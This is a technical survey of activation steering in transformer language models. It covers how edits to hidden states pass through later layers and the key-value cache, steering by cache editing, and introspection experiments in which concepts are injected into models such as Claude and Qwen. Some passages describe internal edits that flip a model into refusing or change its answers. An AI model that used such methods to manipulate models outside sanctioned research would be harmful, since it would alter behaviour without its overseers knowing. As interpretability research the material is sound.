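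For German, the discrete suffix reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. Finding the suffix requires access to the model's internals, but using it doesn't. This result bears on Turner and colleagues' conjecture that steering can produce combinations of abilities that no prompt can, such as eloquent mathematical prose. German is an easy case for the opposite view, since a user can get German answers by asking for them. Akar found that the suffix matched the vector less closely for another behaviour he tested, so how much of an edit a prompt can reproduce seems to depend on the concept.

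## What later layers do to an edit at its own position

Suppose a program adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state of one token after layer $\ell$ and then leaves the model alone. Earlier tokens keep their states, so everything that changes at this position follows from the edit. Let $B^{(m)}(h)$ be the total that layer $m$ adds to the stream here, from its attention and feed-forward blocks together, when it receives the state $h$. With a prime for states in the steered run, the final state is

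$$h'^{(L)} = h^{(L)} + \alpha v + R, \qquad R = \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L}\Big[B^{(m)}\big(h'^{(m-1)}\big)-B^{(m)}\big(h^{(m-1)}\big)\Big]$$

The equation is exact because each layer adds its output to its input. The skip connections, which carry the stream past each block, bring $\alpha v$ to the last layer unchanged. The remainder $R$ is the sum of the changes that the edit causes in later layers' outputs. $R$ can include a $-\alpha v$ term, which cancels the original vector in the final state. It can also be much longer than $\alpha v$, in which case most of the effect comes from how later layers respond to the edit.

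Each layer responds almost linearly to a small edit. It turns a shift $\delta$ into approximately $\delta + J\delta$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which what the layer adds to the residual stream changes with its input. If $J$ multiplies $\delta$ by −1, the layer cancels the shift. If the factor is 0, the shift passes through unchanged, and if it is 0.5, the shift grows by half.

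### Dilution and normalisation

An edit can lose influence even if no layer responds to it, because the norm of the residual stream grows in later layers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in Llama 3.2 1B was 9.26 at the first point measured and 941.86 at the last. Without amplification, an edit with the same norm as the whole state at the first point would have about 1 per cent of the state's norm at the last.

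*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains the growth with a simple model. If 25 layers each add an independent vector of length 1, their squared lengths add up, and the sum has a length of about 5. To overwrite that sum, the next layer has to write a vector of length 5 instead of 1. Once layers write longer vectors to match the stream's length, the growth becomes roughly exponential. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes an architecture that avoids this by holding the stream at a fixed length.

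Dilution can mislead an experimenter who moves a vector between layers. Turner and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" and added it at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, where it had at most a very small effect. They read this as evidence that steering is more than inserting a token. But the states at layer 20 have much larger norms than embeddings do, so the vector may have been too small to have much effect there.

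Normalisation also affects what later blocks receive. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, derive the Jacobian of RMSNorm, here without its learned scale:

$$J_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \frac{hh^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of the edit that is parallel to the state, and the factor in front divides the rest by the state's length. Take the state $(30, 40)$, which has length 50. Adding $(3, 4)$ only makes it longer, so the next block receives the same normalised input as before. Adding $(-4, 3)$, which has the same length but is perpendicular to the state, turns the state by about 6 degrees. If the state had length 500, the same addition would turn it by about half a degree. The skip connection keeps the parallel part, which still lengthens the state, so whatever later layers add turns it less. For very large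 $\alpha$, the normalised input points along $v$, whatever the text was.

### Correction by the next layer

Some layers also cancel part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, neighbouring layers added partly opposite vectors, with a mean cosine similarity of about −0.2. This is far from what chance would produce, since for independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern emerges during pretraining.

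Patrawala and colleagues tested whether each layer responds to what the previous one wrote by multiplying the previous layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before passing it on. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. This resembles self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of earlier ones. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that self-repair may be possible because residual connections create parallel paths through the network, so the model doesn't depend heavily on any one path. For steering, this means later layers can oppose an added vector or restore a direction that a projection removed.

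The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues examined the factors by which the next layer's Jacobian multiplies the directions in which a layer's contribution was strongest (strictly, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetrised version). Where correction was active, the factors clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancelled some directions completely and strengthened others. Elsewhere they clustered around 0. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones, but they didn't test this.

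They also suggest that this correction explains why Anthropic's researchers had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest natural value. In their own data, the correction weakened once they more than doubled the previous layer's contribution. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment scaled vectors that the model itself had written. How strongly the next layer counteracts a steering vector depends on whether the vector lies in the directions that layer cancels.

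*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports a related result in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a noisy draft over many steps. It used probes to read from the hidden states how far this process had advanced, and edited the states at layer 6 to change the reading. In the final layers, the probes gave almost the same readings as without the edit, except when the edit aimed at an extreme value. The Othello model similarly restored a flipped disc within one layer, because earlier tokens still encoded the old board. A model may therefore return to the old value just by recomputing it from information that the edit left intact, so the return doesn't prove that the model has a mechanism for detecting errors.

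### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) measured how the whole stack of later layers in GPT-2 small responds as an edit gets larger. They took the last token's state near the start of the network and rotated it towards a random direction, keeping its length constant. The next-token distribution barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this region of little change around a real state an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial state, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the distribution changed as soon as the rotation began. They warned that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs.

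Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced where the flatness comes from, using GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved that token's early state step by step from one version to the other. If $x$ is the resulting output and $A$ and $B$ are the outputs for the two original texts, the relative distance from $A$ is

$$\frac{\lVert x-A\rVert}{\lVert x-A\rVert+\lVert x-B\rVert}$$

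For some pairs of texts, this value rose steadily from 0 to 1. For others, it stayed near 0, then jumped to near 1 within a few steps and stayed there. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. Fixing the attention outputs at their average made little difference, but doing the same to the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, so plateaus don't require normalisation.

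So the effect of steering need not be proportional to $\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ within a plateau may barely change the output, while a slight further increase may change it abruptly. In *Characterizing stable regions*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe these plateaus as much larger than the regions where a feed-forward block is exactly linear, and as related to differences in meaning.

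A steered state may not have a plateau of its own. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial states out of sparse-autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them like those around real states. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that at many layers in versions of Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, artificial states became shorter while real ones became moderately longer. After further layers, the artificial states began to grow at close to the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this to mean that the layers move unnatural states back towards natural regions.

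A basin is a region where nearby states stay close together through the next few layers. To find basins, researchers drew a circle through a state, keeping vector length constant, and measured how much those layers stretched each part of the circle. Low stretching marks a basin, and high stretching marks a barrier between basins. Real states usually lay in separate basins, while artificial ones often shared one.

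On this account, a vector changes the behaviour when it carries the state over a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct "Why is the sky blue?" and moved only the first response token into the basin that refusals occupy. The model refused to answer. This single example doesn't show how often such an edit works.

A larger test steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, setting the strength separately for each token so that the state landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The test compared this method with a fixed strength and with the best possible strength for each token.

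| Strength of the Chinese vector | Non-Chinese output, Wikipedia (%) | Non-Chinese output, other web text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of means | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Chosen for each token from the basins | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Tuning a single strength brought most of the improvement. The basins added a little more, especially on text unlike the tuning data, but the results still fell clearly short of the best possible choice. This supports the idea that basins matter for steering, but their lowest points are only a rough guide to the right strength.

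### Directions that leave the plateau sooner

Later layers must flatten some edits less than others, because a steering vector works better than random noise of the same length. Heimersheim and Mendel reported in 2024 that turning a state towards another real state ended the plateau sooner than turning it towards a random one. But Heimersheim became less confident in this result a few months later, after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline.

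Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. The test is based on superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its states have dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. Each active feature then interferes slightly with others. If the model also computes with features in this form, then in theory it must suppress the interference while still responding to real features. It should therefore react more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over two.

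They rotated the state $h$ by an angle $\theta$ towards a direction $d$, using only the part $d_\perp$ that is orthogonal to $h$:

$$h(\theta) = \cos\theta\; h + \sin\theta\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

The state keeps its length, so any difference in the response comes from the direction. The edit was at layer 2 in the main experiments. They increased the angle until the change in the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold, and took the median response over 30 short texts. For a pair of directions, this gave the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two, where a mixing angle $\varphi$ sets the proportions, and fitted the exponent $p$ in

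$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^{p}=1$$

With $p = 2$, mixtures break the plateau as easily as the pure directions, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each. With $p > 2$, mixtures need a larger push. Gemma 2 9B gave these values:

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference of means) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
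| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by maximising the change in a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average difference of randomly paired states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

The median exponent for contrastive directions was 2.30. Their exponents also stayed above 2 in five other models, at other layers, and when the researchers added vectors instead of rotating the state. The randomly paired states are an important control because the calculation is the same as for contrastive directions, except that it pairs texts without regard to a concept.

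However, the effect is small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation reduces to $\sin\theta/\sin\theta_1 = 2^{1/2-1/p}$. At $p = 2.3$ this ratio is 1.05, so the mixture needs a push only 5 per cent larger, measured by the sine of the angle. The true figure could be higher if contrastive vectors only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

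Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect general robustness that the model learned rather than error correction. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high exponent that didn't otherwise behave like features. Their data show that the models treat contrastive directions differently from random ones, but don't establish why.

### Growth and decay across the layers

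Jaca and colleagues made much smaller changes to one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured the length of the resulting shift after every layer. The shift grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini. Attention and feed-forward blocks could both stretch the shift, while normalisation counteracted this and skip connections carried the shift onward. They interpret the late decline as the model settling on a next token.

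Their level stretch describes how the size of a shift changes from layer to layer, whereas an activation plateau describes how the output changes as the edit gets larger. In the middle layers, the shift was almost exactly proportional to the initial perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, as expected for perturbations far too small to cross a boundary. Growth in the early layers is also compatible with dilution, because a shift can get longer while making up a smaller share of a stream that grows faster.

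Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus depend on feed-forward blocks, and Patrawala and colleagues found that these blocks do most of the correction between layers. But plateaus and this correction can't be the same effect, because GPT-2 has plateaus and is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic correction between neighbouring layers. Plateaus also persist without LayerNorm, so the contraction that Jaca and colleagues attribute to normalisation can't be the only cause of plateaus.

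The length of a shift does not indicate its direction. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one vector at a time, each for a single layer, and recorded the shift it caused in every later layer. In the Qwen model, each token's shift one layer later had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift over the data set. The similarity then fell but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the end. In the Llama model, the similarity was lowest in the middle layers.

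The shifts soon became almost orthogonal to the vectors trained for the later layers, so an early edit doesn't simply reproduce the vector one would have added later. By the final layer of the Qwen model, however, vectors from all the earlier layers had produced similar average shifts, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The vector added after the last layer was the exception, with a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

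### Why researchers usually edit the middle layers

After the last layer, $R$ is zero because no layers follow. The vector only raises the scores of tokens it aligns with after the final normalisation. In the Qwen model, the token most aligned with the last-layer vector was "To". Sinii and colleagues added the vector at every position, but its effect was concentrated on the first generated token, because under the softmax a fixed boost to a token's score changes its probability much only where that probability is already appreciable. Appending "To" to each prompt, without any steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model the corresponding word was "Step", and with greedy decoding, appending it raised accuracy more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector kept disturbing later tokens.

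Even one later layer can change what an edit does. The vector trained for the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model brought a larger gain than the last-layer vector. Much of that gain came from the last feed-forward block, which turned the edit into a preference for words about procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". Normalisation can still make a layer a poor choice for an edit. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than their neighbours, which Sinii and colleagues traced to the normalisation at the input of layer 25.

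A vector added at a very early layer has to pass through more layers that can dilute, correct or flatten it, and the model may not have computed the concept yet. A middle layer is a compromise between editing early and editing late, but the best layer varies. For example, the "weddings" vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that steering at the middle layer can fail. Billa applied the model's unembedding directly to intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens, and measured how often the correct answer was the top token. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, this never happened before layer 16 for five kinds of question, including arithmetic and capital cities. A separately trained nonlinear network could recover more than 70 per cent of the answers from layer 15, so the information was already present but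 in a form the unembedding could not use. Steering answers from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22. Across all layers and questions, the correlation between the logit-lens score and the steering effect was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51.

Billa measured the probability of a single next token, which favours late edits because $\alpha v$ can reach the unembedding almost directly. In his test on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a vector at the middle layer did affect refusal, which unfolds over a whole answer. Earlier edits have a further advantage for behaviour that extends beyond the next token, because they change the keys and values that all the layers above store for the edited token, while an edit after the last layer changes none.

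## How an edit at one token reaches later tokens

An edit can affect later tokens by two routes. In the cache route, the layers above the edit compute different keys and values for the edited token, and later tokens attend to them. This can change the model's states at those later tokens even if the text stays the same. In the text route, the edit changes which token is generated, and that token becomes part of the input for later tokens.

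### Causal reach

The causal reach of an edit is the set of later states and output tokens that it can change. Take an edit after layer $\ell$ at position $i$. In layer $\ell+1$, position $i$ and every later position can use the edited state, while earlier positions can't. The same holds in every layer above. As long as the text stays the same, the states within reach are

$$\{\,h_j^{(m)} : m>\ell,\ j\ge i\,\}$$

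Layers 1 to $\ell$ compute the same states as before, even at later positions, because nothing below the edit has changed.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the prompt has 100 tokens, and the program edits token 10 after layer 15. The edit can change the states of tokens 10 to 100 in layers 16 to 32, which is 91 × 17 = 1,547 states, or a little under half of the 3,200 that the layers produce for this prompt. Each generated token adds another 17. If the edit came after layer 31 instead, only 91 prompt states could change.

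An edit at token 10 after layer 32 changes only the model's prediction of token 11, because no attention block remains to carry the edit to later tokens. The prompt already contains token 11, so the program ignores that prediction and the edit has no effect on the text. This late in the model, an edit matters only at a position whose prediction the program uses, such as the last prompt token.

Some models limit attention to a sliding window of the last $w$ tokens, so an effect can move at most $w-1$ positions per layer and $(L-\ell)(w-1)$ positions in total. With 17 layers left and a window of 1,000 tokens, the total is 16,983 positions. With a window of one token, the effect never leaves its position, which Jaca and colleagues confirmed by varying the window in their experiments with tiny perturbations of the prompt. At intermediate window sizes, the perturbed and unperturbed runs generated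 the same tokens until the prompt had left the window, and they never diverged afterward.

Causal reach gives only an upper bound on how far an edit has an effect, since a state within reach may barely change. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) expresses the influence of one state on another, to first order, as a sum over directed paths. A path moves up one layer at a time, and in each layer it either stays at the same token or jumps to a later one. With 17 layers left, there are 17 paths to the next token, because the jump can happen in any layer, and 153 paths to the token after that. But a jump contributes little where the attention weight is small. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) uses similar paths to bound how sensitive the last token's final state is to an earlier token. The bound depends on the sum of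 the weighted paths between the two tokens, so both the attention weights and the earlier token's position matter.

Some tokens therefore have far more influence than others, and two edits with almost the same reach can have very different effects. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites evidence that attention concentrates on the first tokens of a sequence, and that chat-template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, are especially important for behaviour such as refusal.

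### What changes inside an attention head

Suppose the edit changes the normalised state of token $i$ by $\delta$. In each head of the next layer, the token's value shifts by $W_V\delta$ and its key by $W_K\delta$. Now take a later token with query $Q$, which the edit hasn't changed yet. Its scaled score for token $i$ changes by $s = Q\cdot W_K\delta/\sqrt{d_k}$, and this multiplies the unnormalised attention weight by $e^{s}$. If the normalised weight was $a$, it becomes

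$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{s}}{1-a+a\,e^{s}}$$

and the head's output at the later token changes by

$$o'-o = a'\,W_V\delta + (a'-a)(V_i-\bar V)$$

where $V_i$ is the old value of token $i$ and $\bar V$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The first term is the new content that the edited token contributes. The second comes from the shift of attention between that token and the others.

Here is an example with three tokens whose values are single numbers. The edit affects the second token.

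| Change to the second token | Attention weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1.5 |
| Value increased by 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 5, 4 | 2.1 |
| Unnormalised weight doubled | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 | 1, 2, 4 | about 1.58 |
| Both | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 | 1, 5, 4 | about 2.58 |

Doubling the weight requires a score increase of only 0.69. This hardly changes the output if the token keeps its old value of 2, which is close to the average of the other values. Combined with the new value, doubling the weight adds almost 0.5 to the output, because the head now gives more attention to a token whose value differs from the others. If a head gives the edited token almost no weight, even a large change in its value will hardly affect the output.

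The later token's own query, key and value can also change, starting from the second layer after the edit. The edited token's query changes too, so it may attend to different earlier tokens, though their states stay the same. Like an edit, a prompt token affects later tokens through keys and values, so researchers can try to make an edit change attention outputs the way a prompt does.

### Measuring where the effect arrives

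Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, measured how strongly each token responds to a change at an earlier one. The experiment shortened one token's input vector by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and compared all later states with those from a normal run. The results form a response matrix for each point in the model:

$$C_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \big\lVert h_j'^{(\ell)} - h_j^{(\ell)} \big\rVert$$

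where $i$ is the perturbed position and $j$ the position at which the change is measured.

The test sequences consisted of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Language models can continue such a repetition by induction, which means that if B followed A the first time, they predict B when A appears again. In Gemma 2 2B, the response at the end of the model was strong at the perturbed token and faded with distance, but it peaked again 63 positions later. That is the position just before the second copy of the perturbed token, where the model has to predict that copy.

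In the early layers, the peak was at a distance of 64, on the second copy itself. It moved to 63 mostly in the second half of the model. GPT-2-XL and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same shift, though at different depths. So an edit's effect can be weak over dozens of tokens and strong again at a later token where the model uses the altered information.

In all three models, the response was proportional to $\varepsilon$ when the vector was shortened by 0.05 to 5 per cent, so a larger perturbation within this range scaled up the responses without changing their pattern. Steering vectors are often much larger than these perturbations, and Luick used only random tokens, so the proportionality may not hold for steering on ordinary text.

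### What the cache retains

Removing the hook stops further edits but leaves the cache as it is. Huang and Liu (2026) showed the consequence in *When Every Choice Is Correct* by following an edit from one token to the next. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. They raised one feed-forward activation in layer 29 (counting from 0) at the last position before the answer, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. The answer changed to 15.

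Qwen3-4B writes numbers digit by digit, so both runs first produced a 1. The edit had ended before the model processed that 1, yet the second digit was different. At that point the two runs had the same text and weights, and only their caches differed. The only cache entries that had changed were those in layers 30 to 35 at the edited position, exactly the ones the edit could reach. When Huang and Liu copied those entries from one run into the other, the second run reproduced the first run's continuation.

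They also swapped smaller parts of the cache and measured $\log P(7) - \log P(5)$ for the second digit, which was +0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it. The entries from layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68 per cent of this difference. Within those two layers, swapping only the values accounted for about 54 per cent of the full difference and swapping only the keys for about 14 per cent, so in this case what the edited token contributed mattered more than how much attention it received.

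Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit had changed the answer, which could happen only because 17 and 15 were almost tied. In the other 17 prompts of the set, the log-probabilities of the two answers were at least 3 apart. On a new prompt, a slightly stronger edit reduced the second-digit margin only from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17. An edit can therefore have a measurable effect through the cache without changing the text.

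Discarding the cache and processing the same text again without the edit restores the original states. Recomputing only the edited token's entries may not be enough, because later tokens' entries also contain effects of the edit. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) demonstrated this with a changed word. The prompt contained a rule, such as that an order may be cancelled only while its status is "pending", followed by an order's status. Li changed the status to "shipped", which should reverse the decision, and updated different parts of the cache.

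Llama 3.1 8B kept its old decision when only the keys and values of the status itself were refreshed, scoring −0.028 on a scale from 0 (old decision) to 1 (new decision). Recomputing everything after the status gave 1.0. A few later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks, held most of the effect. Across three models, replacing the keys and values of the eight most influential tokens gave 0.74 to 0.79, while replacing those of eight random tokens gave at most 0.035.

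However, refreshing the status alone could be enough if the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and on Qwen3-8B this restored the right decision every time. Li attributes this to the reasoning tokens, which attend to the status again. Li changed a word instead of a hidden state, but the effects of a steering edit spread through the same attention blocks and into the same cache.

### Editing the cache directly

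Since later tokens use only the cached keys and values of an earlier token, a program can also edit those and leave the residual stream alone. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, call this cache steering. After prefill, they change the keys and values of a single token in every layer, once:

$$K_\ell \leftarrow K_\ell + c_k S_\ell^{k}, \qquad V_\ell \leftarrow V_\ell + c_v S_\ell^{v}$$

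Belitsky and colleagues aimed to make small models reason step by step. They recorded the keys and values at the last prompt token in two sets of prompts. One set contained example questions with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and the other contained the same questions with only the answers. The vectors $S^k_\ell$ and $S^v_\ell$ are the differences between the two sets' mean keys and mean values, without normalisation.

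Editing the cached keys and values of a prompt's last token comes too late to affect the first token of the answer, because the model has already used the unedited entries to predict it. One fix is to append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt. The model processes this token after the edit, so its prediction of the first answer token depends on the steered entries.

The table gives accuracies averaged over six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, using the individual results with greedy decoding. The prompt in the second column was "Let's think step by step". For activation steering, Belitsky and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream at one middle layer for every generated token.

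| Benchmark | No steering | Prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 59.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 49.1 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 67.5 |

Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat activation steering in 19, but the simple prompt in only 13. The gains in accuracy were small, with practically none on arithmetic, but the change in style was much larger. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 297 tokens on average with cache steering, 175 with the prompt and 156 with neither. In Llama 3.1 70B, cache steering raised accuracy on a subset of MATH from 66.2 to 73.6 per cent, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7. Both raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 40.4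 to 45.0 per cent.

To test finer control, Belitsky and colleagues built vectors from reasoning in five styles and applied them to SmolLM2 360M. For stepwise, causal and analogical reasoning, 90 to 95 per cent of the model's answers had the intended form. The figure was only 35 per cent for a format that states a strategy before carrying it out, and 15 per cent for one that labels each premise. Some of the failures repeated the word "Strategy:" over and over, which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly.

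Cache steering is also fast, taking about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model, while activation steering took about 15. Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering is more stable too. An edit to the residual stream passes through all the layers above it, and its effects accumulate if the program repeats it at every token. No layer transforms a cached entry further, so a program can edit a token's entries in every layer without the edits altering one another.

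The edited token doesn't accumulate the effect across layers, but later tokens can. When a later token attends to a steered entry in layer 5, its state changes, which changes its query in layer 6, where it attends to another steered entry. The comparison with activation steering also varies the layers, positions and number of edits together, so it doesn't show which of these differences caused the improvement.

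Researchers disagree about whether to edit the keys. Many models encode word order by rotating each key by an angle that depends on its position, so a vector taken from one position may not fit at another. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) calls arithmetic on such keys destructive and steers only the values. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, Belitsky and colleagues found that accuracy changed little as they varied the key strength between 0 and 0.4, and was highest at 0.3. The best value strength was about 6. Their method seems to work mainly through the values, like the edit in the number experiment.

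### When the edit changes the text

In one published example of cache steering, the unsteered answer began by naming the correct option, while the steered answer began with "To understand why". Once those words are in the text, the model would probably continue with an explanation even without the steered cache.

The text route can change states that the cache route can't. A different token has a different embedding, so in the 32-layer example all 32 of its states can change instead of 17, as can those of every later token. If the program discards the cache and processes the steered text again without the edit, the cache route disappears, but the changed tokens still affect what the model writes next.

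The text also changes abruptly, even when the hidden states change gradually. With greedy decoding, the text stays the same until another token becomes the most probable. As Huang and Liu increased the strength of their edit, the probabilities shifted smoothly, but the answer stayed 17 up to 87.5 per cent of full strength and was 15 at full strength. Jaca and colleagues likewise found that a small perturbation can persist for many tokens before it changes the text.

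In ordinary steered text, both routes act together, and a test in *Future Lens* (2023) shows why they are hard to separate. The test takes a single hidden state from a text that continues with "New York City", puts it in place of the last state of an unrelated prompt, and checks whether the model then generates all three words. The transplanted state could determine "City" through the cache, but "City" is also a likely continuation of "New York" in any text. To isolate the cache route, an experimenter has to keep the text the same in the runs with and without the edit.

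### Edits to earlier tokens with the text held fixed

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used edits of this kind to study whether Claude models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey added a steering vector for a word to the residual stream, a method called concept injection, and then asked the model about it. One of Lindsey's criteria, internality, requires that the internal state not influence the report through text the model has sampled, which rules out the text route.

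In the clearest test, Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector at the tokens of the original sentence, before the inserted reply, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The text was identical in both cases, so the difference had to come through the altered states of the earlier tokens.

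Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The model disowned the inserted word less often when the vector matched it than when the vector represented a random other word, so the content of the edit mattered. Adding the matching vector at the tokens of the follow-up question, which come after the inserted reply, had no similar effect. The edit worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model and was ineffective at two-thirds of the depth, where a different test in the same paper worked best.

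In a related test, Lindsey added a word's vector at the tokens of a sentence and asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. At moderate strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 could often do both. The edit therefore often left enough information for the model to copy the original sentence, and whether it gave that sentence or the added word depended on the later question.

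Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the edit from the question more strictly. They fixed the whole first turn of a conversation and steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at layers 21 to 42, only while it built the cache for that turn. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, steering raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Without the document, steering raised it only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Whether an edit in the cache has any visible effect can thus depend on the later prompt.

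The cache also contained information about which concept it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and, near the end of the network, measured the probability of each digit. In the best setting, these probabilities carried 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17. Programming was identified correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and death 89 per cent, but cats and bread never were. A tendency to write words related to the concept can't explain the result, because the answer was a digit whose meaning changed with the order of the list.

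### Finding the edited sentence

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, asked similar questions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found a serious problem with yes-or-no tests. They added vectors of length 1, with strengths from 1 to 5, at the tokens of a single sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought at that sentence. They measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO", which was −3.96 without an edit, and counted a trial as a detection if this difference rose.

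On this measure the model was 97.3 per cent accurate at layer 0 and a strength of 5, but early edits pushed it towards "yes" whatever the question was. Hahami and colleagues found this by making the same edits before factual questions to which the answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same layer and strength, the logit difference rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. Even after the increase of 3.19, the average logit difference for the detection question was about −0.8, so "no" was still the more likely answer.

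This control undermines yes-or-no detection in this model but not necessarily in others. Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on clear factual questions, but by up to 26 points on questions the model often gets wrong. Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

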